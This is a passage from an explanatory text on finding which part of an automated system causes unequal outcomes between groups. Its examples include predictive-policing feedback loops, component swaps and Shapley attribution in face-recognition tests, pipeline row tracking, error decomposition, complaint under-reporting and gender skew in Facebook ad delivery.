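One officer patrols either district A or district B each day. An urn holds a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each crime recorded in B. Each morning someone draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

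When both districts have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on luck and on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Someone reading the records would never learn from them that the districts have the same crime rate.

When the rates differ even slightly, the loop runs away. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of days in A and 11% of days in B. Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols should match crime, so B should get 11 ÷ 21, or 52.4%, of them. But once B has 52.4% of the balls, the chance that the next new ball is black is

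(0.524 × 0.11) ÷ (0.524 × 0.11 + 0.476 × 0.10) ≈ 54.8%

This chance is always higher than B's current share, so B's share keeps growing until B gets every patrol. Yet the officer records every crime found and the draw follows the records exactly, so the recording and the draw would each pass a separate test.

Crimes that residents report don't depend on where the officer goes, so they weaken the loop. If reports and the officer's discoveries count equally, the formula in the paper gives B 53.6% of the patrols in the long run, still slightly above the correct share.

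Simulations based on drug-crime data from Oakland, California, compared the two districts with the most recorded incidents. The right share for the top district was 56.7%, but the urn converged on 100% when it used only the incidents the officer discovered. PredPol, a commercial system that Los Angeles police used at the time, fluctuated wildly from run to run and did not settle at the right share.

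The correction is to discard discovered crimes more often in the district that gets more patrols. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police discard 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. New records then arrive in proportion to

A: 0.9 × 0.1 × A's crime rate

B: 0.1 × 0.9 × B's crime rate

and the two patrol factors cancel out. With this filter on its input, PredPol's predictions fluctuated around the correct share, and nobody had to change the software itself. Giving each record a weight that falls as patrols increase would work in a similar way and waste less data.

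These simulations show where software would send officers, but they don't measure whom the officers would stop or arrest. They also assume that officers and residents record crime at its true rate everywhere. Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction might fail if they don't, and the complaint data from Kansas City suggest that residents' reports, at least, can be very uneven. If officers overlooked half the crimes in one district, the corrected system would learn the wrong rate and send too few patrols there.

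The correction needs at least an occasional patrol in every district, because a district with no patrols produces no discoveries to keep or discard. A bank that automatically refuses everyone below a threshold has the same problem. It has no repayment records for those applicants, so it can't learn about them by discarding or reweighting the records it does have. It would have to approve a few of them at random.

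## How can a test hold the model fixed and change the other parts?

If every part of a product passes its own test but the product still treats two groups differently, a tester has to experiment on the whole product. The most direct way is component substitution, in which the tester replaces one part of the working system, leaves the rest alone, and checks whether the gap between the groups changes. The home-repair platform in effect did this when it replaced its star ratings with a thumbs up or down.

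### The procedure

Suppose an office door opens when a camera photographs an employee and a face-recognition model matches the photograph to one on file. At the first attempt, it opens for 98% of employees in group A and 88% in group B. To find out how much of this 10-point gap comes from the camera, a tester could take these steps:

1. Choose a measure that covers the whole system, here the share of employees who get in at the first attempt. Counting only the photographs that reach the model would leave out anyone the camera failed to capture.
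2. Freeze the model, including the threshold that a match score has to reach. A tester who lowers the threshold to suit a new camera has changed two things at once.
3. Replace the camera, and send the same people past the old one and the new one.
4. Compare the gap between the groups, as well as the overall error rate. Record which group does worse, because a new part can reverse a gap.
5. Do the same for other parts, including the model, and then for combinations of parts.

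The last step matters because parts affect one another. Suppose the four combinations of camera and model give these gaps:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old camera | 10 points | 7 points |
| New camera | 4 points | 3 points |

If the employer replaces the camera first, the gap falls from 10 points to 4, so the camera seems to account for 6 points. Replacing the model then removes only 1 more. In the opposite order, replacing the model removes 3 points and replacing the camera removes 4. The effects overlap, since the two replacements remove 6 and 3 points separately but only 7 together. Perhaps the old model fails on dark photographs, and for some employees either a brighter photograph or a better model is enough to prevent the failure.

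### Dividing the credit

Neither order is more correct, so a common solution is to average the results from both. The camera gets (6 + 4) ÷ 2, or 5 points, and the model gets (3 + 1) ÷ 2, or 2 points. This average is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how partners should divide a joint profit. According to *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023), Shapley set out four conditions for a fair division and proved that only one method meets them all. Two of the conditions are that the shares add up to the total and that a part that never changes the result gets nothing.

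For any number of parts n, the credit of part i is the sum, over every set S of the other parts, of

[|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of parts in S, and v(S) is how many points the gap shrinks when the tester replaces those parts. The factorial n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and 0! is 1. In the example, v is 6 for the camera, 3 for the model and 7 for both, and each weight is ½.

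The other 3 points of the gap remain with both new parts, so the test doesn't show what causes them. They could come from the lobby lighting, the photographs on file, or a weakness that the old and new parts share.

Engineers already use this method to explain performance. *Concorde* (2025) divides the slowness of a computer processor among its hardware components. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to software agents with four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. The researchers started with a weak language model in every module, swapped in a stronger one in all 16 combinations, and measured how many tasks the agent completed. Neither paper compares groups of people, but a tester could use the same procedure with a gap between groups as the measure.

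Each extra part doubles the number of combinations, so ten parts would need 1,024 tests. The Shapley value can also mislead a buyer. If an employer already has the new camera, buying the new model would reduce the gap by only 1 point, although the model's Shapley value is 2.

### One matcher with eleven cameras

Face recognition provides the best evidence from real substitutions, largely because the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests whole systems with volunteers at a site in Maryland. Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, explain that international standards define three kinds of test. A technology test runs one component on a fixed collection of images. An operational test measures a system in real use, where many things vary at once and privacy rules often limit what testers know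 about the people. A scenario test sends volunteers through a complete system in a controlled imitation of real use, so testers know who each person is and can record every failure.

In 2018, DHS ran a scenario test that used the same matcher throughout, the model that scores how similar two photographs are. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019) report the results in *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*. Eleven commercial acquisition systems, each with its own camera, photographed 363 volunteers, and one leading commercial matcher compared all the photographs with ones on file. People with darker skin got lower scores for genuine matches and took longer to get through. The effect on scores varied between systems and was almost negligible for the most accurate one.

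Since the matcher was always the same, acquisition must have caused the differences between systems. The matcher may still have contributed, because a better one might have coped with the worst system's photographs, just as a new model helps with the old camera in the office example. A lower score harms someone only if it falls below the threshold, so the differences in scores don't show how many people were rejected.

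Later tests combined many cameras with many matchers. Sirotin and Vemury (2021) analysed 148 camera-matcher pairs from the 2019 and 2020 tests. For each pair, they fitted a statistical formula that predicted volunteers' scores from eight characteristics, including race, sex, age, height and measured face lightness, then kept only those that improved the prediction. Face lightness stayed in 61% of the formulas and race in 6%, and every formula that included race also included lightness.

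This fits the idea that cameras cause much of the difference, because a camera responds to light and not to a racial category. But a matcher could also be worse at comparing dark faces. Scores could also have differed by race in more than 6% of systems, because race and lightness overlap, and race adds little to a formula that already contains lightness. A system that gives lower scores to darker faces will still tend to give lower scores to Black people.

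A cleaner test in the same analysis kept the camera and matcher the same and changed only the photograph on file. When the file photographs came from earlier days, sex affected scores in 46% of the formulas, with men scoring higher. When they came from the same day, the share fell by more than half. Biometric Update's *Race, gender bias in matching algorithm remain* (2023) gives a possible reason, that women change their styling more often than men. If so, how often an organisation renews its stored photographs affects how well its system works for women.

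Some tests measured the complete result, whether the system both captured a volunteer's image and matched it correctly. DHS required a success rate of 95%. Of the 60 systems in the 2020 test, 32 reached that rate for white volunteers without masks and 22 for Black volunteers, according to AFCEA's *DHS Testing Shows Masks Complicate Racial Picture on Facial Recognition* (2021).

The 2022 test was the best suited to swapping components. It paired each of four acquisition systems with each of ten matchers and used 575 volunteers, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. This lets a tester compare the cameras across all ten matchers and the matchers across all four cameras. About 26 of the 40 combinations identified at least 95% of people with medium skin tones, but only nine did so for every skin tone, according to Nextgov's *DHS tests show facial recognition tech has varied results, but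 gaining ground* (2023). The errors generally came from the cameras, some of which had trouble exposing photographs of dark skin correctly.

### Mugshots and border photographs

A much larger study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used the same face-matching algorithms on different kinds of photographs. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images from government files. The images included mugshots, which police had taken with standardised equipment and lighting, and border photographs, which officers had taken quickly in whatever light the building had.

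In mugshots, the algorithms missed genuine matches least often for Black people, but in the border photographs they generally missed them most often for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Grother and colleagues found that dark faces in the border photographs were often under-exposed, which they attributed to bright light in the background rather than to the camera. If they are right, the part to replace is the lighting or the backdrop.

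This is weaker evidence than a scenario test. The mugshots came with each person's race and the border photographs with each person's country of birth, so the study compares different people grouped in different ways. Black people's good results in mugshots might also be due to less time between their photographs. NIST did not try to establish causes.

False matches, where an algorithm takes two people for one, were far more common for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa than for people from Eastern Europe, even in high-quality photographs from immigration applications. Rates differed between countries by up to a factor of 100. But several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false-match rates for East Asian faces. The gap changed with the algorithm while the photographs stayed the same, which suggests that it came from the model, and probably from its training data.

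Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022) give figures for both parts together in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*. They sorted mugshot-style photographs by skin brightness and ran two matchers on pairs of photographs of different people. For each matcher, they set the threshold so that about one in 10,000 pairs of white men would match falsely. The table shows the false match rates for men.

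| | ArcFace (open source) | Commercial matcher |
|---|---|---|
| White men, both photos well exposed | 0.0096% | 0.0096% |
| White men, both much too bright | 0.0255% | 0.0166% |
| Black men, both photos well exposed | 0.0374% | 0.0034% |
| Black men, both much too dark | 0.0462% | 0.0051% |

Bad exposure, which usually meant too dark for Black people and too bright for white people, raised the rate in every row. Changing the matcher had a larger effect. With well-exposed photographs, the rate for Black men was about four times the rate for white men with ArcFace, but about a third of the white men's rate with the commercial matcher. Wu and colleagues sorted existing photographs rather than relighting people, so the brightness figures may also reflect other differences between the photographs.

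Skin tone alone doesn't seem to cause false matches. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes experiments, limited to Black men, that compared the image pairs most likely to produce false matches with ordinary pairs. The mix of skin tones was nearly the same in both groups. Cameras and lighting therefore seem to explain more of the missed matches than of the false ones.

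### A detector that missed dark faces

The 2025 study by Cook and colleagues goes furthest in tracing a gap to one component. It tested two kiosks that photograph travellers without a human photographer. Both were in limited use while their owners prepared them for wider use. The researchers call them System A and System B.

Each of 624 volunteers used System A and then System B. A system failed to acquire someone if it took no photograph or if the photograph failed its own quality check. System A failed for two people (0.32%) and System B for 44 (7.05%). Because the same people used both, the researchers could look only at those with different results, of whom 43 failed just on System B and one just on System A. McNemar's test, the standard test for such pairs, gives

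(|43 − 1| − 1)² ÷ (43 + 1) = 38.2

where chance alone would rarely produce a value above 3.84. Everyone used the kiosks in the same order, which is a small flaw, but order could hardly explain so large a difference.

System B failed for 17.7% of the volunteers in the darkest band of measured skin lightness and for nobody in the lightest. It failed for 9.4% of Black volunteers and 4.0% of white volunteers, and for 24.1% of people who wore a head covering and 4.6% of people who didn't. When the researchers separated these effects statistically, they estimated a failure rate of 8.03% for the darkest skin and 0.45% for the lightest. An operator can ask people to take off their glasses or a hat, although some people wear head coverings for religious reasons.

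The researchers suspected the face detector. System B used an old detector from OpenCV, a free library whose Python version is downloaded over half a million times a day. They ran that detector and two others on System A's photographs and on the enrolment photographs, which staff had taken of each volunteer against a grey background. The table shows how often each detector failed to find the face.

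| Photographs | OpenCV's old detector | Dlib | Newer neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | 0.32% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| System A | 8.36% | 4.02% | 0.00% |

On System A's photographs, the old detector failed about as often as System B had, and for similar people. Its estimated failure rate rose from 0.28% for the lightest skin to 24.34% for the darkest. The second figure has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The newer detector found every face in the same photographs, so the photographs alone did not make detection impossible.

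The controlled enrolment photographs produced almost no failures with any detector. A developer who tested only on such photographs would have found nothing wrong, which may be why System B went into limited use with this fault.

The old detector and the kiosk photographs together caused the overall failure rate of 8.36%. Switching to enrolment-quality photographs alone would remove 8.04 percentage points, and switching to the newer detector alone would remove all 8.36. Averaging each change's effect over the two orders in which they could be made splits the blame almost equally, with 4.02 points for the photographs and 4.34 for the detector. The detector is surely easier to replace, because a busy airport can't photograph everyone against a grey background.

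A replacement can bring its own unfairness. Dlib's detector failed half as often as OpenCV's, but its failures depended mainly on height, with an estimated rate of 0.02% for the shortest volunteers and 22.80% for the tallest. Comparing only the overall rates, or only the rates by skin tone, would not reveal this.

The researchers never installed the newer detector in System B, so their experiment shows that the old detector can produce such a gap, but not that replacing it would remove all of System B's gap. System B also failed more often on older people. This did not happen when the detector ran on System A's photographs, so another part of System B may have caused it. The researchers left System B's own photographs out of the comparison because they under-represented the people it had failed to capture. For the same reason, samples that got through the old version of any part are a bad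 test of its replacement.

After a failure, staff have to check the traveller's identity by hand. The experiment counted failures among volunteers, not delays among real passengers. A DHS report in January 2025 described similar differences between systems that the TSA, the US airport security agency, was using or developing. Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reports that in a test with over 1,600 volunteers, the agency's identity-checking machines captured and matched faces more than 99% of the time, with no significant difference by race or skin tone. But in a prototype for a faster security lane, the step that checks for a face before taking a picture worked only 88% to 97% of the time, and less often for people with darker skin. MeriTalk reports that DHS was adding a way to take the picture manually and evaluating new algorithms for that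 step.

### Does a face detector count as part of the model?

Some descriptions of face recognition imply that the face detector is part of the model. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* describes a face-recognition algorithm as having three parts: a detector, a feature extractor that turns the face into numbers, and a comparator. Grother and colleagues also treat the detector as part of the component that produces those numbers.

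System B, however, used its detector to decide whether it had a usable photograph before any matcher received it. For someone choosing or auditing a matcher, such a detector is part of acquisition.

One product may contain two face detectors, one in the camera's software and one inside the matcher. A tester who swaps the matcher also swaps its detector, and may mistake better face detection for better face comparison. Grother and colleagues recommend that reports name the stage where a gap arose, whether at the camera, in the quality check, in detection and feature extraction, or in recognition. A developer then knows what to replace, whether or not the detector counts as part of the model.

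### Simulated repairs

If a tester has no better part to install, people can correct the existing part's output by hand and feed the corrected version to the rest of the system. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) did this in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* with a system that captions photographs. Its first part lists words for the objects and activities in the picture, its second turns those words into 500 possible captions without using the picture, and its third chooses the best caption.

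Paid online workers corrected the word lists, removed captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, and picked the best of the final ten candidates. The researchers reran the system after each kind of correction, and other workers judged the captions. The test used 1,000 photographs.

| Parts corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Word list | 68.0% |
| Caption writing | 59.3% |
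| Final choice | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected improving the word list to help most, but correcting the final choice helped more. The three separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, while correcting everything gained 29.1, so here the corrections helped slightly more together than separately. These five results aren't enough to calculate Shapley values, which would also require testing the three combinations with two corrected parts.

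Some corrections made the result worse. In one photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the word list wrongly included a computer. After the workers removed it, the caption writer described a person instead of a bear, because it treated a bear in glasses as unlikely. Correcting only the activities in the word lists lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. A part can depend on the mistakes of the part before it, so a bad result after a repair doesn't prove that the repaired part worked properly beforehand.

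Nushi and colleagues did not compare groups of people, but their method would suit a bank that suspects its record linkage of causing a gap in approvals between groups. Staff could find the correct history by hand for 500 applicants from each group, without knowing each applicant's group, and run the same lending model on the corrected files. If the gap closes, the linkage caused it. Careful staff will make fewer mistakes than any software the bank could buy, so the result shows the most that a repair could achieve. The method works only where people can understand and correct a part's output, such as a linked record. They can't do this with the list of numbers that a feature extractor makes from a face.

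### Live experiments

Companies that run websites can test a replacement on real users. In an A/B test, the company randomly gives some users the new version and the rest the old one, then compares the two groups. Random assignment removes the main weakness of the rating-scale study, where everyone switched at once.

Most companies look only at averages in these tests. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, added a measure of inequality to the experiments at LinkedIn, the professional networking site. They applied it to every kind of change, including algorithms, interfaces and infrastructure. Their measure is the Atkinson index, which economists use for incomes:

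A = 1 − [average of x^(1 − ε)]^(1 ÷ (1 − ε)) ÷ average of x

Here x is a user's result, such as the number of visits, and ε measures how much the company dislikes inequality. Suppose ε is 0.5 and users average five visits. If everyone makes five, A is 0. If half make one visit and half make nine, the average of the square roots is 2, its square is 4, and A is 1 − 4 ÷ 5, or 0.2. A company with this ε would be as satisfied with four visits from everyone as with this unequal split, although the total would be 20% lower.

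After more than a year and thousands of experiments, the researchers report that changes with no effect on the average often helped some users and harmed others. Making the site faster or more reliable helped the least active members most, probably because more of them had slow devices or connections. So server code can affect who benefits from a product, even though it is not part of the model.

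Another change alerted job seekers within minutes of a suitable job appearing. It increased activity more among poorly connected members than among well-connected ones, and reduced inequality in job applications. The researchers suggest that well-connected members already heard about such jobs from their contacts. LinkedIn multiplied the published figures by a random number to keep them confidential, so they show the direction of the effects but not their size.

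The index needs no data on race or sex, so it can pick up gaps nobody thought to look for. It can also miss a serious gap. If women make nine visits and men make one, and a redesign reverses this, A stays at 0.2. So a company still has to compare the groups it is concerned about. LinkedIn's experiments measured activity and applications, and more applications don't necessarily lead to more jobs.

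A live experiment can also use the two-by-two design. A bank could randomly assign each applicant to the old or new form and, separately, to the old or new model. Before starting, the bank would have to decide whether it may knowingly give some applicants a form it believes is unfair.

### Cost and retraining

All these methods need many people. IDSL, the laboratory that staffs the Maryland site, says a scenario test typically needs hundreds of volunteers. Even that may be too few to compare groups. If a kiosk fails for 5% of 300 people in one group and 9% of 300 in another, the margin of error on the four-point difference is about four points. Dividing the volunteers further, for example into older women with dark skin, leaves very few people in each group. Simulated repairs are cheaper. All the corrections to the captioning system cost $1,850, but that price covered three parts, and untrained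 workers could do the tasks.

Freezing the model can make a test understate what the new camera could achieve. A model trained on photographs from the old camera may have adapted to that camera's faults, and could do worse at first with better pictures. Freezing the model also hides most of the effect of parts that act through the training data, which is why the chest X-ray study retrained its model each time.

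When a part supplies both live inputs and training data, as the loan form does, a tester needs to measure the gap three times. The first measurement uses the old form and the old model. The second uses the new form with the same model, and shows the immediate effect of the change. The third uses the new form with a model retrained by the same method on records from that form, which adds the effect of the training data. If the gaps are 10, 7 and 4 points, the old form caused 3 points through what applicants could enter and another 3 through what the model learned.

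Training involves chance, so two models trained on the same data can have different gaps. The tester should retrain several times on the old records as well, to see how much the gap varies by chance. The two sets of records should also be the same size, or the tester may mistake an effect of extra data for an effect of the new form. The third measurement takes the longest, because the bank first has to collect new applications and then wait to learn who repays, which takes at least two years for a two-year loan.

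## How can the cause be traced when parts cannot be swapped?

Component substitution requires access to the parts, which many people who suspect a fault don't have. A researcher outside Facebook can't replace its advertising auction, and a city can't replace its residents with people who complain more. Even a bank can't send last year's applicants back through a form it has since changed. These testers have to rely on stored records and what they can observe from outside the system, which usually support weaker conclusions than an experiment.

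### Following rows through the code

A developer who has the preparation code can at least find out which steps drop people from the data. Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter describe a free tool for doing this in Python programs, mlinspect, in *Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines*. Before the program runs, mlinspect wraps its function calls in extra code that records their inputs and outputs. During a single run, it identifies the operations the program performs, such as joining tables, filtering rows or filling in missing values. It attaches a note to each row, such as the person's age group, and carries the note from step to step. After each step it counts the rows in each group and warns the developer if a group's share has fallen by more than a chosen amount.

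*mlinspect* (Grafberger, Guha and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example with two people aged 60 and two aged 20. Both older people and one younger person live in postcode 123. A line of code that keeps only this postcode raises the older group's share from 50% to about 67%, and the tool highlights that line.

The notes are most useful when the program has already dropped the column that a tester needs. The main example in both papers is a program that predicts which patients will have serious complications. It has to work equally well across ages and races, but it drops the age-group column early and later keeps only patients from certain counties. If those counties have younger populations, the filter removes older patients, and a tester cannot see this in the table because the age-group column is gone.

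For a bank's training data, the counts might look like this:

| After this step | Group A | Group B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load applications | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20.0% |
| Join to repayment histories | 7,840 | 1,800 | 18.7% |
| Delete incomplete rows | 7,448 | 1,350 | 15.3% |
| Keep a random half | 3,724 | 675 | 15.3% |

The last step removes the most people but doesn't change B's share. If the bank sets the warning at two percentage points, the tool flags the deletion of incomplete rows but not the join, which lowers B's share by 1.3 points. Because mlinspect checks one step at a time, as Grafberger (2024) points out in *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans*, a long series of such small losses could halve a group's share without a single warning. Comparing the last count with the first would catch this.

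Row tracking misses anyone who never had a row, such as the women who gave up at the broken page of the loan form. It also misses wrong values, since a patient whose oximeter read three points too high is still counted. And a group can keep its share of the rows while its mix of outcomes changes, for instance if a step deletes mainly the members of B who repaid their loans. A tester can detect that by counting the rows for each combination of group and outcome.

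The tool handles programs built from the standard operations of certain popular libraries, but it may miss custom code. When a step merges duplicate records, mlinspect follows only one of the originals to save time. If the two originals listed different races for the same person, the count would depend on which one it followed.

A fall in a group's share of the data also doesn't prove that the model treats the group worse. To measure that, the developer has to retrain the model without the suspect step. Grafberger describes a later tool, mlwhatif, that automatically rewrites the program to run such variants and reuses the computation they share. This is component substitution again, and it is possible only because the developer owns the code.

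### Splitting a gap in error rates

Suppose a model makes more mistakes for one group, and a developer wants to know whether to collect more people, collect more facts about each person or choose another kind of model. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's expected error into three parts:

expected error = noise + bias + variance

The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

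gap = |(noise₀ − noise₁) + (bias₀ − bias₁) + (variance₀ − variance₁)|

"Expected" means the average over all the training sets that the developer might have drawn, and "bias" has a narrow statistical meaning here.

| Part | What it measures | What a difference points to |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The error that even the best possible predictor would make with these inputs | Missing features |
| Bias | How far the method's typical prediction is from the best one | A model class that doesn't suit one group |
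| Variance | How much predictions change from one training set to another | Too few examples of one group |

For example, if income follows a curve with age in one group and a straight line in the other, a model limited to straight lines will have higher bias for the first group. For yes-or-no predictions, the formula weights the parts, because a random change in a prediction can correct a mistake as well as cause one.

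Variance is the easiest part to estimate. The developer retrains the model on many random samples of the data and measures how much the predictions disagree. Training on larger and larger samples also shows how much more data would help. Errors usually fall along a curve of the form

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of examples from the group and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose α is 1.4 and β is 0.5 for both groups, but δ is 10% for A and 13% for B. With 4,900 people from A and 400 from B, the errors are 12% and 20%. Collecting another 4,500 people from B would reduce its error to 15% and the gap from eight points to three.

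Those last three points are noise, bias or both, and the two are hard to separate. Measuring noise directly would require many people with identical inputs and different outcomes, but in a table with a hundred columns, hardly any two people match. Developers can compare near matches instead, though no such estimate is reliable without further assumptions about the data. Comparing two models is easier. The noise is the same for both, so it cancels out, and developers can estimate the difference in bias.

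The researchers tried this on census records of 32,561 people, with a model that predicted who earned over $50,000. It missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 cut this gap by 40%. But from the fitted curves, they estimated that even unlimited data would leave a gap of about four points in missed high earners and an eight-point gap in false alarms, which were more common for men.

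To find out which features might be missing, the researchers looked for groups in which the gap between men's and women's error rates was unusually large. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of high-earning men. The available columns may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, so the researchers suggest dividing managerial jobs into finer categories, though they did not collect the data to test this.

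In a second test, a model predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. White patients made up 71% of the data but did not get the most accurate predictions, so group size alone did not explain the differences in accuracy. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. All these results concern the model's output, not anyone's pay or treatment.

The method only partly separates the effects of data collection from those of the model. Variance depends on both, since a flexible model needs more examples than a simple one. Noise doesn't depend on the model, but it combines everything that makes the inputs less informative, including a question missing from the form, a failed join and an unreliable sensor. The method also treats the recorded outcomes as correct, and Chen, Johansson and Sontag set aside historical bias in those outcomes. The calculation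 therefore misses faults such as the grading penalty for surnames late in the alphabet.

### Counting people who report the same problem

Stored complaints raise a different difficulty, because problems that nobody reports are missing from the data. A district with 30 reported potholes may have 100 potholes, of which residents report 30%, or 50, of which they report 60%. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) prove in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* that one cannot tell such cases apart using only the list of reported problems. But cities often record duplicate reports of the same problem, and these provide the missing information.

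The first report proves that a problem exists. From then until the city deals with it, every further report reveals how quickly residents respond to a problem that is certainly there. The simplest version of the estimate is

reporting rate λ = further reports ÷ total time the known problems stayed open

If reports arrive independently at a steady rate of λ a day, residents take 1/λ days on average to send the first one. Suppose the known potholes in one district stay open for a total of 100 days and receive 50 further reports. The rate is 0.5 a day, so residents take two days on average to first report a new pothole. In another district, known potholes receive only ten further reports over the same total time, so the average is ten days.

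The same assumptions give the share of problems that nobody reports. For a problem that lasts T days, the chance of no report is e^(−λT). If potholes last ten days, residents never report 0.7% of them in the first district and 37% in the second. The estimate doesn't use the true number of potholes.

The researcher has to choose carefully when to stop counting, because stopping just before the second report would always give a count of zero. Liu and colleagues stopped when the city inspected or repaired the problem, or after 100 days if that came first. They also removed repeat calls from the same person and used a statistical model to account for the problem's type and severity.

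They applied the method to 223,416 requests made between 2017 and 2020 about New York's street trees. The table gives the estimated average wait for a first report about a tree of average size.

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or pavement problem, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

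Reporting was faster in areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents, although each link was modest. The usual shortcut of counting reported problems per tree would have misled the city, because areas with higher counts per tree had slightly lower reporting rates. A similar analysis of over 900,000 reports in Chicago also found large differences between areas, but some of the links with income and other characteristics differed.

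The method also helps to locate the delay. Adding the estimated wait for a report to the recorded waits for an inspection and a repair gives the total time that residents live with a problem. For the most dangerous trees, this was within two days in Manhattan and 14 days in Queens. In the Bronx, residents reported these problems quickly but the city was slow to resolve them, so a campaign to encourage reporting would not have addressed the main cause of the delay. The evidence therefore covers the service that neighbourhoods received, though no predictive model was involved.

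This method depends on people reporting independently. It suits potholes and fallen trees, which many strangers pass, but not bedbugs in a flat, where the few people who know about them probably talk to each other. A city that discards duplicate reports can't use it.

### Why fewer women saw a job advertisement

Outsiders can also trace a gap by listing possible causes and checking each against whatever they can observe. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker did this in *Algorithmic Bias?* (2018) with the career advertisement that Dwork and Ilvento cite as an example of unfair competition. The advertisement offered information about careers in science and technology. Lambrecht and Tucker ran it on Facebook in 191 countries and asked Facebook to show it to both sexes. It appeared 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women.

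Women clicked on 0.167% of the advertisements they saw and men on 0.131%, so Facebook did not learn to show the advertisement to men because women clicked less. Women were not harder to reach either, since they used Facebook more actively than men. To test whether Facebook had learned from prejudice in each country, the researchers compared the gap with World Bank figures on women's work, schooling and legal equality. They found no significant relationship, though this is weaker evidence because many countries had no figures.

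The remaining explanation was price. Advertisers on Facebook bid against each other for each person's attention, and Facebook's suggested bids averaged about five cents more for women than for men. A campaign with the same maximum bid for everyone would therefore lose more auctions for women. Lambrecht and Tucker add that, at one online retailer, women who clicked on an advertisement were more likely to buy something than men who did, which may be why advertisers pay more to reach women.

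The difference did not show up in the campaign's bills, because it paid 12.1 cents a click for both sexes. For example, suppose a campaign will bid up to 20 cents and pays the highest rival bid when it wins. The highest rival bids are 12, 14, 16, 18 and 25 cents for five men, and 14, 16, 22, 25 and 30 cents for five women. The campaign reaches four men and two women, paying an average of 15 cents for each group. Its bills leave out the auctions it lost, just as a bank's repayment records leave out the applicants it refused.

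The published figures allow a rough check on whether the gap was largest where women cost the most.

| Age | Extra showings to men | Extra suggested bid for women |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 15% | 2 cents |
| 25–34 | 34% | 13 cents |
| 35–44 | 45% | 10 cents |
| 45–54 | 37% | 3 cents |
| 55 and over | 22% | 8 cents |

The match is fairly good up to age 44 and poor after that. The bid estimates are imprecise, but prices don't seem to explain everything. Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on rival bids "suggestive rather than conclusive", because they couldn't observe the auction. When they repeated the test on Instagram, women did click less than men, so the first explanation remains possible there.

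Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, went further by varying what an advertiser controls. They first ran identical advertisements with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% men at the lowest budgets and under 45% men at high ones, which supports the explanation based on prices.

Then they kept the budget, the target audience and the timing the same and changed only the advertisement. An advertisement about bodybuilding reached an audience over 75% male, and one about cosmetics reached an audience over 90% female. Both faced the same rival bidders, so prices alone could not have caused the difference. The advertisement's picture had by far the largest effect.

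The skew appeared from the start, before many people could have reacted to the advertisements. To check whether software was classifying the pictures, the researchers made some of them almost completely transparent, so that people saw only a white square. The advertisements targeted all American users, but the audience was still 58% male for invisible pictures of stereotypically male subjects and 44% male for stereotypically female ones. Facebook was evidently using the picture file to predict who would be interested. Real job advertisements showed the same pattern, and those for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female.

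Lambrecht and Tucker ruled out learning from clicks on their own advertisement and from national culture, but not a prediction based on the advertisement's content. Facebook's software may have classified a picture about science and engineering as more interesting to men. Prices probably contributed to the gap between men and women, but they can't tell from their data how much came from the auction and how much from such a prediction.

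Neither study tracked whether anyone got a job. Some of the skew in job advertisements may also reflect who is qualified, and *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) proposes a way to separate that part of the skew from the part caused by the platform's other choices.

### Why alerts miss small groups

A company that monitors its product can notice a new fault early, but only if the fault affects enough people. Suppose a model normally makes errors in 10% of cases, and its error rate for one group rises to 13%. To judge whether this could be chance, a monitoring tool can calculate

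z = (0.13 − 0.10) ÷ √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ n)

where n is the number of cases. A value above about 1.96 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, counting differences in either direction. With 10,000 cases, z is 10 and the problem is obvious. With 200 cases, z is only 1.4, because 26 errors instead of the expected 20 could easily be bad luck. Ali and colleagues used a standard formula for the range of plausible rates. At 95% confidence, it gives 12.4% to 13.7% for the large group and 9.0% to 18.4% for the small one.

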